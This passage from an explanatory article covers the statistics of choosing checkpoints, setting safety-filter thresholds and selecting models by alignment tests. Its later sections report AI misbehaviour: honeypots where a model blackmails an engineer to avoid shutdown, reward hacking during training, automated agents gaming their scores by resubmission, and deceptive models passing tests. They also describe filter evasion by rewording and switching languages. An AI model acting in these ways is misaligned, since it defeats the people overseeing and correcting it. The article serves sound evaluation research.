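Almost all of the apparent gain disappeared on the other half, even though each half had between 250 and 2,000 questions. The formula for equally good candidates gives about the same inflation for 11 checkpoints and 660 questions if each pair of checkpoints disagrees on 9% of the questions. Most of the 1.33-point gain was therefore luck rather than a benefit of careful checkpoint selection.

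The training schedule may explain why the last checkpoint was hard to beat. Chang and colleagues lowered the learning rate steadily through each run, so the final updates were small and the late checkpoints were probably similar. The main alternatives were earlier checkpoints, which had less training. The results may not apply to much larger models or to runs that become unstable.

### A search agent chosen on 36 questions

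Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own attempts, can be less stable. Verma's 4-billion-parameter language model was trained this way, and its scores fell by 7 to 11 points when he tested it on 500 questions per dataset instead of about 36. On the small NQ set, it seemed to match a published 7-billion-parameter search agent, but on 500 questions it scored about 6 points below the agent's published score.

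Drops of this size are unsurprising when a checkpoint is chosen using so few questions. But sampling error probably doesn't explain the gap of almost 8 points between Verma's two evaluations on 500 questions per dataset. He lists several possible causes, including different questions, a different rule for extracting answers and a change in the search index. He hasn't determined which is responsible and doesn't claim to know the true average. One practitioner's runs can show how a small set misleads a developer, but not how large the effect usually is.

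Verma also describes a run in which keeping the last checkpoint would have been a mistake. The agent found ways to earn reward without answering correctly, and its reward stayed at about 0.50 while its accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. A validation set too small to rank neighboring checkpoints with similar accuracy can still detect a fall this large. On 500 questions, if two checkpoints disagreed on 15% of them, the standard error of the difference would be 1.7 points, well below the 7-point fall.

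Some researchers try to select checkpoints without a validation set. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses measures of the model's uncertainty that the training program calculates as it runs. Testing such a method still requires enough questions. In that paper, one model's last checkpoint scored 47.5% on a math competition, with a reported uncertainty of ±4.3 points, which is large enough to hide most of the gains discussed here.

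### Earlier lessons from research with few labels

Researchers developing methods for scarce data had already found that apparent gains could depend on how they selected models. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver et al., 2018) examined methods that learn from a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. Researchers often tuned these methods on validation sets with more labels than the training set. A user with that many labels would train on most of them, leaving a validation set too small to show reliably which method is better.

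*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares methods for training models to work on data from new sources, such as photographs from a camera that wasn't used in training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method the same tuning budget and selection rules. None of the specialized methods beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than about a point on average. They argued that a method is incomplete unless its designers say how to select the model.

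In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) found a similar problem with choosing prompts. Researchers had claimed that language models could learn a task from a handful of examples, but they had often used many more to choose the prompt. When Perez and colleagues used only the handful, the prompts they chose were only slightly better than random picks and much worse than those chosen with a large held-out set. Chang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on checkpoints, comparing selection with a default that needs no validation data.

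### When the last checkpoint or an average is the better default

A developer can also average the weights of several checkpoints into one new model. Unlike averaging scores, this changes the model that users receive. *Trajectory Soup*, a 2026 paper on combining training runs, traces one widely used version of weight averaging to 2018.

A simplified picture explains when averaging weights should help. Near the end of training, suppose the loss is shaped like a bowl with curvature h, and each checkpoint misses the bottom by a random amount with variance v. A single checkpoint then has an average excess loss of hv/2. For K checkpoints with independent deviations, the average of their weights has an excess of only

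hv / 2K

If the model is still moving toward the minimum, however, including older checkpoints makes the average lag behind. A lag of b adds hb²/2 to the loss. Averaging therefore helps when the random deviations are large compared with the progress still being made. This fits earlier results, summarized in *Trajectory Soup*, in which averaging helped more at high learning rates and with checkpoints spaced further apart.

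*Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*, a September 2026 paper, shows both sides of this trade-off, though the differences are very small. Across five repetitions of training, an average of 16 checkpoints that gave more weight to recent ones improved on the last checkpoint by 0.0011 bits per byte. An equally weighted average of 32 checkpoints at the same spacing was 0.0008 worse than the last checkpoint.

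The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) found that a weighted average of the language model's last six pretraining checkpoints was consistently better than any of the six, and the developers released that average. Results were more mixed in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), which tested 22 averages on the same benchmarks used to choose the best single checkpoint. An equal average of the last 13 checkpoints ranked best among the averages, but the single checkpoint was slightly more accurate in English (77.39% against 77.28%).

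That 0.11-point difference is hard to interpret because the developers had chosen both models on the benchmarks used to compare them. Averaging can avoid the selection problem if developers decide in advance how many checkpoints to average and with what weights, but these developers tried 22 averages and then had to choose among them.

The last checkpoint is a sensible default when the developer planned the length of the run, lowered the learning rate toward zero and sees no large drop in the validation score. Choosing among the checkpoints with only a few dozen validation questions is more likely to give users a slightly worse model than a better one. But if the developer used earlier validation scores to decide how long to train, those scores also helped select the last checkpoint, and its score on the same questions may be inflated.

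A fixed average may help when the learning rate is still high at the end, or when late checkpoints keep fluctuating around a stable level. It doesn't fix a collapse, because including damaged checkpoints could make the result worse. If the validation score falls by much more than its sampling error, the developer should return to a checkpoint from before the fall.

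## How trustworthy is a safety threshold set on few examples?

A developer who can't rank checkpoints reliably can default to the last one. A safety threshold has no such default, so somebody has to choose a number, often from a few dozen or a few hundred examples.

People use the word "threshold" for two different numbers. A cut-off is the score above which a classifier flags a case, such as a message that a filter should block. A release limit is the failure rate above which a company holds a model back or adds safeguards. Selection bias can affect both, because a developer can keep moving a cut-off until the results look acceptable, or keep testing new models until one has a failure rate below the release limit.

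### Placing a cut-off by ranking harmless examples

Suppose a filter gives higher scores to messages that look more harmful. To choose a cut-off, the developer scores n harmless messages, called the calibration set, and places the cut-off at one of those scores. The filter then flags the j calibration messages that score above it. Its false positive rate, the share of all harmless messages that it flags, will differ somewhat from j/n.

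The size of that difference doesn't depend on how the filter works. For each calibration message, take the share of all harmless messages that score higher. If the messages are a random sample and no scores are tied, these shares are n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The false positive rate at the cut-off is the (j + 1)th smallest of them, which follows a Beta distribution:

false positive rate ~ Beta(j + 1, n − j)

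The average of this distribution is (j + 1)/(n + 1). The rate exceeds a limit α only if at most j of the n random numbers fall below α, so

P(false positive rate > α) = Σ C(n, i) × α^i × (1 − α)^(n − i), summed from i = 0 to j

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i messages out of n.

If the cut-off lies just above the highest of 100 harmless scores, j is 0 and the sum reduces to (1 − α)^100. The filter flags none of the calibration messages, and on average it will flag about 1% of new harmless ones. But the chance that it flags more than 2% is 0.98^100, or 13%.

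If a developer tries to meet a 5% limit by using the lowest cut-off that flags at most 5% of the calibration set, the true error rate will exceed the limit about half the time. This happens because the measured rate is a nearly unbiased estimate of the true one, and the developer has set it right at the limit. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method on 1,000 simulated datasets with about 500 examples of each class. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

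Neyman-Pearson classification keeps one type of error below a limit and makes the other as rare as possible within that limit. Tong and colleagues' method does this for any classifier that produces scores. It chooses the lowest-ranked cut-off for which the sum above is at most δ, the accepted chance of exceeding the limit. With 500 harmless examples, a limit of 5% and δ = 5%, the developer can leave only 16 scores above the cut-off, rather than 25 (5% of 500). In the simulated data, a cut-off with a false positive rate of exactly 5% would miss 36% of the harmful cases. The safer cut-off has an average false positive rate of 3.4% and would miss about 43%.

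### The smallest calibration set that can support a limit

No cut-off taken from the ranking is safer than the one at the highest score. If even that one exceeds the limit too often, the calibration set is too small. Its chance of exceeding the limit is (1 − α)^n, so the developer needs (1 − α)^n ≤ δ, or

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

At 95% confidence (δ = 5%), this gives 59 harmless examples for a 5% limit on wrongly blocked harmless messages, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. On a service that receives a million harmless messages a day, even a 0.1% limit allows 1,000 of them to be wrongly blocked daily.

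The minimum applies only to the examples held out for setting the cut-off. The guarantee doesn't require any particular number of training examples, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out. More training data can help the filter catch more harmful messages, but the limit on false positives holds even for a poor filter.

A developer with only the minimum number of examples has to set a much stricter cut-off than the limit requires. The table shows this for a limit of 1% at 95% confidence.

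| Harmless examples | Scores allowed above the cut-off | Average false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% |
| 500 | 1 | 0.40% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% |

With 299 examples, the filter flags on average only a third as many harmless messages as the limit allows. A lower cut-off would catch more harmful messages, but the developer can't show that it is safe.

The tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes. Its calculation assumes a target error rate of 10%, for which 1,000 examples typically give a true rate between 8% and 12%. For a target of 1%, the same number would usually give a true rate between about 0.5% and 1.7%, a much wider range relative to the target.

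### Catching all of 40 harmful examples

Harmless messages are usually plentiful, but the filter's miss rate, the share of harmful messages it fails to flag, has to be measured on harmful ones. Suppose the developer fixes the cut-off, then tests the filter on 40 harmful messages, and it catches all of them. A filter with a miss rate of m does this with probability (1 − m)^40, which drops to 5% when m is 7.2%. The developer can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is at most 7.2%. For a test of n harmful messages with no misses, this upper bound is approximately 3/n. If the filter had missed one of the 40, the bound would be 11.3%.

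The developer could instead place the cut-off just below the lowest of the 40 harmful scores. The filter would then necessarily catch all 40, but the bound would still be 7.2%, because the ranking argument applies from the bottom of the scores as well as from the top. However, a single harmful message with an unusually low score can force the cut-off so low that the filter flags a large share of harmless messages.

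Tong and colleagues had similarly few examples when they applied their method to predicting state-led mass killings. Only 60 of their 6,365 observations preceded a mass killing. Their method uses half of these for training, which leaves 30 for setting the cut-off. Even if the classifier caught all 30, they could only guarantee with 90% confidence that the miss rate was at most 7.4%. They suggested that a 20% limit on misses might be reasonable for someone willing to accept false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases.

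### Several classifiers and one calibration set

These guarantees apply to one classifier chosen before calibration. Suppose a developer trains ten filters, uses the same 299 harmless messages to set a cut-off for each, and wants to flag at most 1% of harmless messages. The developer then releases the filter that catches the most harmful messages. Each filter has a 5% chance of exceeding the limit, so if these errors were unrelated, the chance that at least one filter exceeds it would be 40%. The released filter is also more likely to be one that exceeds the limit, because a cut-off set too low by chance catches more harmful messages.

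The developer can correct for choosing among several filters by dividing δ by the number of filters, which raises the minimum from 299 harmless examples to 528. Choosing the filter on other data first and then calibrating only that one needs fewer calibration examples.

Learn Then Test, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learn then Test*, handles a whole list of candidates on one calibration set. A candidate can be a classifier with a particular cut-off, or any combination of settings. The developer proceeds as follows:

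1. Fix the list of candidates without looking at the calibration data.
2. For each candidate, assume that its error rate is above the limit, and calculate a p-value, which bounds the chance of a calibration result at least this good under that assumption.
3. Keep the candidates whose p-values are small enough, after correcting for the length of the list.
4. Release any of the candidates that remain.

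With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate on the final list is within the limit, so the developer can reuse the same calibration data to pick the most useful candidate.

The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which compares each p-value with δ divided by the number of candidates. Suppose the developer has 200 harmful examples, ten candidate filters and a limit of 5% on misses. At 95% confidence, a filter tested alone could miss up to 4 of the 200 and still pass, but with the correction each of the ten can miss no more than 2.

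The more candidate rules are compared, the more examples the correction for multiple comparisons requires, which is a problem when examples are scarce. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) accepted an image classifier's predictions only when a measure of its uncertainty was low enough. Gogulapati compared 315 combinations of uncertainty measure, cut-off and calibration-set size. To be certified as having an error rate of at most 5%, even a combination that made no errors had to accept at least 171 calibration images, compared with 59 for one rule fixed in advance. With 250 calibration images, two of the five uncertainty measures couldn't meet the requirement at any cut-off. With 1,000 images, the best measure accepted 85% of the test images, and 2% of those predictions were wrong.

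Fixed-sequence testing avoids the correction by ordering the candidates beforehand, usually with the most cautious first. The developer tests each one at the full level δ and stops at the first failure. An unsafe candidate can get onto the final list only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which has a probability of at most δ. With the 200 harmful examples, each filter could again miss up to 4 and pass, but the developer would have to stop at the first filter that missed more.

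A developer can try every cut-off for one filter's false positive rate without any correction. Raising the cut-off never makes the filter flag more messages, so the cut-offs are ordered from cautious to permissive. Error rates that can both rise and fall as the cut-off moves don't have this advantage. The developer still has to apply the high-confidence test at each cut-off instead of only comparing the measured rate with the limit.

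### Cut-offs for published safety classifiers

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) compares ways of setting cut-offs for classifiers that output a score between 0 and 1. Four of its six datasets concern moderation or safety, and the other two concern document search. The calibration sets have between 250 and 1,051 examples. Messoudi and Mansar limit the false omission rate, which for a safety filter is the share of allowed inputs that are harmful.

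One of the classifiers was Qwen3Guard, a small open model for detecting unsafe content. Messoudi and Mansar tested it on prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text to make a language model misbehave. If its scores were accurate probabilities, a cut-off of 0.15 would keep the false omission rate (the share of allowed inputs that are attacks) below 15%. But 47.8% of the inputs it allowed were attacks. Attacks made up half of the test inputs, so it missed about 92% of them. Using Learn Then Test with 1,051 calibration examples, they chose a different cut-off. At that cut-off, 13.5% of the allowed inputs were attacks, and the filter still allowed 93% of harmless inputs.

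The table shows results for 47 combinations of classifier and dataset, each at six limits from 5% to 50%, which makes 282 settings. The second column leaves out settings where a method found no cut-off or where the filter allowed no test inputs.

| How the cut-off was set | Settings with a measured rate | Rate above the limit on test data | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the limit, trusting the scores | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 points |
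| Measured rate within the limit on the calibration set | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 points |
| Learn Then Test at 90% confidence | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 points |

Cut-offs based on the measured rate exceeded the limit about half the time, as in Tong and colleagues' simulation, though usually by little. Cut-offs based on trusting the scores exceeded it less often but by much more. Learn Then Test was the most reliable method but often found no cut-off. At a limit of 5%, it found one for only 10 of the 47 combinations. Because the test sets were finite, some of the small excesses in the table are probably measurement error.

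The false omission rate is meaningful only alongside the share of harmful inputs, which was between 44% and 67% in the moderation and safety tests. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, a filter that allowed everything would have a false omission rate of 0.1%. A developer who expects rare attacks should limit the miss rate instead.

Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) had less reliable results with a similar approach in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*. Their system decides which inputs a cheap model can handle, using a cut-off set on about 300 calibration examples. They aimed for at most a 10% chance that the failure rate on those inputs would exceed a chosen limit. When they found a cut-off, the measured failure rate exceeded the limit in 21% of cases for a 10% limit and in 36% for a 5% limit.

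Uddin and colleagues attribute this to the small number of calibration examples left above strict cut-offs. Their search may also have contributed. It starts with the most permissive cut-off and moves to stricter ones until one passes. They justify this procedure by fixed-sequence testing, but that method requires stopping at the first failure. If the search continues after a failure, each additional unsafe cut-off it tests is another chance for one to pass by luck.

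Their results don't by themselves disprove the 10% guarantee, because it covers every attempt to find a cut-off, including those that find none. For the 10% limit, they made 210 attempts and found 34 cut-offs, 7 of which exceeded the limit on test data. The same applies to Learn Then Test. At 90% confidence, at most 10% of attempts should produce an unsafe cut-off, but the unsafe share of the cut-offs it produces can be higher. For example, if a developer tested only unsafe filters, every filter that passed would be unsafe.

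### A guarantee on average

A weaker guarantee needs fewer examples. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, keep the expected error on the next case below a limit, averaged over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. To limit misses with n harmful examples, the developer chooses the highest cut-off for which

(misses on the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

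The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the filter misses the next harmful message. Suppose the cut-off lies just below the lowest of 40 harmful scores. The filter misses the next harmful message only if that message scores below all 40. Since each of the 41 messages is equally likely to have the lowest score, this happens with probability 1/41, or 2.4%.

The same 40 examples therefore support a bound of 2.4% on average, but the bound rises to 7.2% at 95% confidence. The average covers calibration sets that give miss rates well below 2.4% as well as sets that give higher ones. The filter's true miss rate has a 37% chance of being above 2.4% and a 13% chance of being above 5%. A company that calibrates hundreds of filters on separate samples may care mostly about the average, but one that releases a single filter to block requests for help with biological weapons has only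 one calibration set, so it needs the bound that holds with high probability.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut. The error is the share of a polyp's area that the model misses. They set a limit of 10% and calibrated on 1,000 images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the error averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, the error exceeded 10% in about 45% of the splits. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only the average error.

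The method also requires that a stricter setting never increases the error on any example. Missed harmful messages meet this condition, because lowering the cut-off never adds new misses. If the condition fails, the expected error can be far above the limit. A developer can restore the guarantee by replacing each example's error with the largest error it has at that setting or any stricter one, but the resulting cut-off may be too cautious to be useful. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this per-example correction with applying the same correction to the average error. Correcting the average is less cautious, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of large calibration sets.

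*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) explains why it matters that a stricter setting never increases the error by dividing the proof into two steps. First, when this condition holds, leaving out one example has little effect on the chosen cut-off. Second, this stability implies that the expected error is controlled. A method that is stable for another reason can therefore have a similar guarantee. Differential privacy protects a reused test set through a similar kind of stability.

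### New kinds of cases and deliberate evasion

All these methods assume that future cases come from the same source as the calibration set. If the source changes, neither the average guarantee nor the high-probability one holds. A false positive rate measured on English messages may double when the company opens its service in another country, whether the developer used 299 examples or 300,000. More examples don't correct a systematic blind spot either.

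A filter can also meet its limit overall while failing completely for one group of cases. The tutorial on conformal prediction gives the example of a method that is always right for 90% of the population and always wrong for a group that makes up the other 10%, which gives it an error rate of exactly 10%. For a safety filter, the smaller group could be harmful messages in a rare language. People who want to get around the filter would switch to that language, and the miss rate would rise far above 10%.

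A guarantee for the average harmful message doesn't cover attackers' messages, which aren't a random sample because attackers choose them to get past the filter. Suppose a filter misses 5% of harmful messages, and each rewording of a harmful request has an independent 5% chance of getting through. Someone who tries 14 rewordings would succeed about half the time. Real rewordings share the same content, so the filter may catch them all, but an attacker who learns from each refusal may need only a few attempts.

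Harmful inputs change more than harmless ones when new attacks appear, so some researchers build detectors from harmless examples alone. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's internal activations to flag inputs that look unlike the harmless ones. On Llama 3 8B, the paper's best method scored a random harmful input higher than a random harmless one 93.7% of the time. A probe, which is a simple classifier, did so 97.2% of the time when trained on the same kind of activations from both harmless and harmful examples.

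A developer can set the cut-off of such a detector using only harmless examples. New attacks wouldn't affect its guaranteed false positive rate, as long as ordinary use stayed the same. But the guarantee doesn't cover how many of those attacks the detector would miss.

### Release rules and repeated attempts

A company might release a model only if it fails no more than 2 of 100 test cases. A model that fails exactly 2 could still have a true failure rate well above 2%, as high as 6.2% at 95% confidence. A model with a true failure rate of 5% passes 12% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% is rejected 8% of the time.

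Good models sometimes fail by chance, so developers have a legitimate reason to try again, but retrying also makes it more likely that a bad model will pass. Suppose a developer makes ten models, each with a true failure rate of 5%, and tests each on a separate sample of 100 cases. If each model has a 12% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.88^10, or about 72%.

| Attempts on separate samples | Chance that a model with a 5% failure rate passes |
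|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 3 | 31% |
| 5 | 47% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 20 | 92% |

The result is the same if the developer tests one model up to ten times and stops when it passes. This can happen without cheating if ten teams each test one model, or one team makes ten attempts to fix a problem, and nobody counts the attempts.

If all ten models face the same 100 cases and fail on exactly the same ones, the chance that at least one passes is 12%, the same as for a single model. If instead half of each model's failures are on cases where all ten fail, and the other half are unrelated, the chance is about 42%.

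Reusing the sample is much worse if the developer can see which cases the model failed. They can train the next version on those cases, and it may then pass even though its failure rate on new cases is still 5%. The 12%, 42% and 72% figures assume that the developer doesn't use earlier results to change the models. If they do, the chance of passing could approach 100%, unless the company restricts access to the test set.

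If each attempt uses a separate sample, the company can allow for retries by using a stricter rule. To keep the total chance of releasing a model with a 5% failure rate below 5% over ten attempts, it can limit the chance per attempt to 0.5%. A test of 100 cases can't meet that limit, because such a model has a 0.6% chance of passing without a failure. A test of 104 cases with no failures allowed does meet it, but a model with a 1% failure rate would pass only 35% of the time.

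A larger sample makes the rule fairer to good models. If the company uses 300 cases per attempt and allows up to 5 failures, a model with a 5% failure rate has a 0.23% chance of passing a single attempt and about a 2.3% chance of passing at least one of ten. A model with a 1% failure rate has a 92% chance of passing on its first attempt, the same as under the original rule. The company therefore needs three times as many cases per attempt, and it has to count every attempt, including those by other teams and on models it later abandoned.

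## What happens when models are chosen by alignment tests?

Many of the test cases behind release rules now measure a model's own conduct, such as whether it deceives users, sabotages work or resists being shut down. An alignment test puts a model in situations where it could do these things and counts how often it does. A developer may also use the test as a validation set, by running it on several checkpoints, or on models trained with different recipes (combinations of training data and methods), and then keeping the best one or revising one that failed.

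### What Anthropic says about its practice

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic responds when a test exposes bad behavior. Its main example is a set of honeypots, fictional scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team forms a hypothesis about the cause, tests it with experiments, and tries solutions until one does well on an evaluation held out from training. The team then applies that solution to a full-scale training run.

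The evaluation is "held out" in the sense that the training data doesn't resemble it, but its results still guide which solution the team keeps. Kutasov and colleagues mention going through "many variants of datasets" but don't say how many, which a reader would need to know to estimate the winner's curse. They report that Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in these scenarios, and caution that this doesn't guarantee safety in situations they haven't tested.

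Researchers who assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 said in 2025 that they had not deliberately reserved any test for the final assessment. If they had relied heavily on one test during training, they gave others more weight in that assessment. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early checkpoint of the model and advised against releasing it, but didn't test the version Anthropic released.

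Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) states that the company continued to refrain from training on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. That statement covers only training, so a developer could follow the same rule and still choose between checkpoints based on what their reasoning reveals.

### Why selecting may be safer than training

Some alignment researchers hold that choosing models by a test is much safer than training them to pass it. An argument from March 2025 uses the example of a developer with a long list of training recipes, 10% of which produce aligned models, meaning models that behave as intended. The test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The developer picks a recipe at random, trains a model, and discards it if it fails, repeating this until a model passes.

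Out of 100 recipes, 10 give aligned models, of which 9 pass. The other 90 give misaligned models, of which 9 also pass. A passing model is therefore aligned with probability 9/18, or 50%. In general, Bayes' rule gives

P(aligned | pass) = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of recipes that give aligned models, s is the share of aligned models that pass, and f is the share of misaligned models that pass. The developer needs between five and six attempts on average, but the number of attempts doesn't change the 50%, because each new recipe is an independent draw from the same list.

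Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty. If every misaligned model that fails could pass after a small change in weights while remaining misaligned, training will probably find that change. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10%. The 50% figure follows from the assumptions, but this result rests on an intuition about how training behaves.

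The argument's proponent grants that selection is much less useful under worse assumptions. If only 1% of recipes work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Combining several such tests could help. If the tests make independent errors, the same formula gives a model that passes seven of them about a 56% chance of being aligned.

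The recipes may not be independent either. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all the recipes work and a 90% chance that none do. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If one model fails before another passes, the chance drops to 10%, and after two failures it is about 1%. Each failure is evidence that none of the recipes work, so a developer who forgets the failures will be far too confident in the model that passes. Real recipes probably fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

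### Luck and blind spots

A misaligned model can pass a test for two reasons. The first is sampling error. A model that misbehaves in 5% of the situations the test covers has about a 10% chance of behaving well in all 45 that the developer tries. The second is a blind spot shared by every test case. The model may misbehave only in situations that no test case resembles, such as tasks that last for days, or only when it doesn't recognize that it is in a test.

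Fresh examples of the same kind would expose the lucky model but not the other one. The table shows the probability that a model is aligned after it passes one, two or three sets of fresh examples, assuming that 10% of recipes work, as before, and that aligned models fail each set 10% of the time by chance.

| Sets passed | Misaligned models pass by luck | Misaligned models pass through a blind spot |
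|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 47% |
| 3 | 99% | 45% |

In the last column, testing on more sets makes the result slightly worse, because some aligned models fail the extra sets and all the misaligned models that passed the first set pass the others too. Only a different kind of test would improve the result.

Selection can also concentrate errors where people are least likely to notice them. AISI argues that when AI agents do alignment research, optimization pressure leaves the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how "undetected systematic errors" could remain in convincing research and lead developers to believe wrongly that they have aligned the next model. The same could happen when people choose among recipes, since they discard the ones with faults they can see.

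### When revision becomes training

When a model fails, developers usually read the transcripts, work out what went wrong and change the recipe. This is adaptive reuse, and it weakens the argument for selection because the next candidate is no longer a random draw. The keep-if-better loops described earlier automate the same process.

The effect of revising models that fail the test depends on how many become aligned and how many merely learn to pass. In the example with 100 recipes, 81 misaligned models fail. Suppose the developer revises them, and 8 become aligned and pass, while another 32 pass but remain misaligned. Of the 58 models that then pass, only 17, or 29%, are aligned. If 32 become aligned and 8 pass while still misaligned, 71% of the passing models are aligned.

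Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of scenarios similar to the honeypots used to test its alignment. The best version of this data reduced its rate of misbehavior on the honeypots from 22% to about 3%, and more data reduced it to about 1%. But the training didn't reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. They call the approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

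Training on a different dataset, in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, improved honeypot results by a similar amount with 1/28 as much text. It also gave better results on an older version of the audits. Only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had any training on the scenarios that resembled the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also differ in other ways, so the honeypot training may not explain the whole difference.

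Researchers disagree about how much developers can use a test to select models before its results become unreliable. Supporters of selecting models with alignment tests note that machine learning routinely relies on validation sets and that overfitting to them is usually mild. That evidence comes largely from test sets with thousands of examples and concerns models that have no reason to behave differently during a test. Critics of the Claude Opus 4 assessment argued that if a developer keeps revising a model until it passes the tests, the released model is certain to pass, so the result is weak evidence of alignment. A deceptive model that recognized the tests would have received the same reassuring assessment.

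Researchers who worked on the assessment replied that they had mostly searched for new ways to make the model misbehave, rather than running a fixed set of questions, and hadn't tried very hard to improve the results by revising the model. They also thought that a deceptive model would probably have shown signs of deception at some earlier checkpoint. But one of them conceded that searching only delays the problem, since a developer can keep revising the model until the search finds nothing. He agreed that these methods wouldn't be enough for future models that can hide their goals.

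*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates many rounds of selection without using real models. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, each with a true value and a score on the alignment test. Models with higher scores are more likely to be copied into the next generation. In one version, 10% of the available beliefs came from a deceptive group that is harmful but scores well. By the end, 32% of the beliefs in the population were harmful and scored well. Deception fell significantly only when the evaluator improved, the test kept changing and new beliefs kept appearing. These results depend heavily on the assumption that deceptive beliefs score as well on average as the best genuine ones. The simulation shows what selection does when a test misses a lot of harmful beliefs, but it doesn't measure how many real tests miss.

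### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 training methods

Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested selection on real models in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), first published in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The agents tried about 150 methods per failure on small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

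The study gave its tests separate roles:

1. Agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks per failure and tried to raise them. They never saw the test questions.
2. The researchers took the leading methods and chose the one with the best score on another benchmark, which the agents didn't know about.
3. They tested the chosen method with Petri, a program in which one language model invents scenarios, holds a conversation with the model under test, and rates its worst behavior from 1 to 10.

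Chen and colleagues state that they used the second benchmark as a validation set for this choice and Petri as the test. To get a fair result on the second benchmark, they used the method that ranked first on the agents' own benchmarks. That method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. In the Petri audits, the chosen methods also did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison.

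Transfer depended on using several benchmarks. In one run, agents saw scores on only one prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 71% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one on that benchmark. Of two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. The agents had found a method that worked only on the first benchmark, since sampling luck is unlikely to explain a gain as large as 71%. With 200 questions and a starting score of 50%, picking the best of 150 equally good methods would close only about 19% of the gap.

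Three larger runs on jailbreaks had similar results. Each winner improved on the benchmark its team was scored on, but its average change on held-out benchmarks was close to zero. Some methods scored well by making the model refuse almost everything. A separate check rejected methods that made the model refuse harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for those that passed.

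Chen and colleagues also ran Petri on methods from different parts of the ranking for two of the failures. Lower scores are safer.

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all of the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking. For deception, the top-ranked method was no safer than the middle one, within the margin of error. Small models may have little room for further improvement, or the benchmarks may have provided no more useful information. The order at the top may also be partly luck, and four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell.

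Some agents tried to exploit luck in the scoring by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, and 26 of those cases involved this tactic. One agent described resubmitting as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the resubmissions reached the top three in its ranking.

The reserved tests also had limits. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose ones that measure the same mechanism as the agents' benchmarks. For deception, that mechanism was lying under pressure, so the results don't show whether the model would also lie when instructed to. For power seeking, the reserved benchmark used different games from the same collection as the agents' benchmark. The check on general ability was weak because, with 200 prompts, it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Every chosen method passed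 it, even though scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by up to 12 points.

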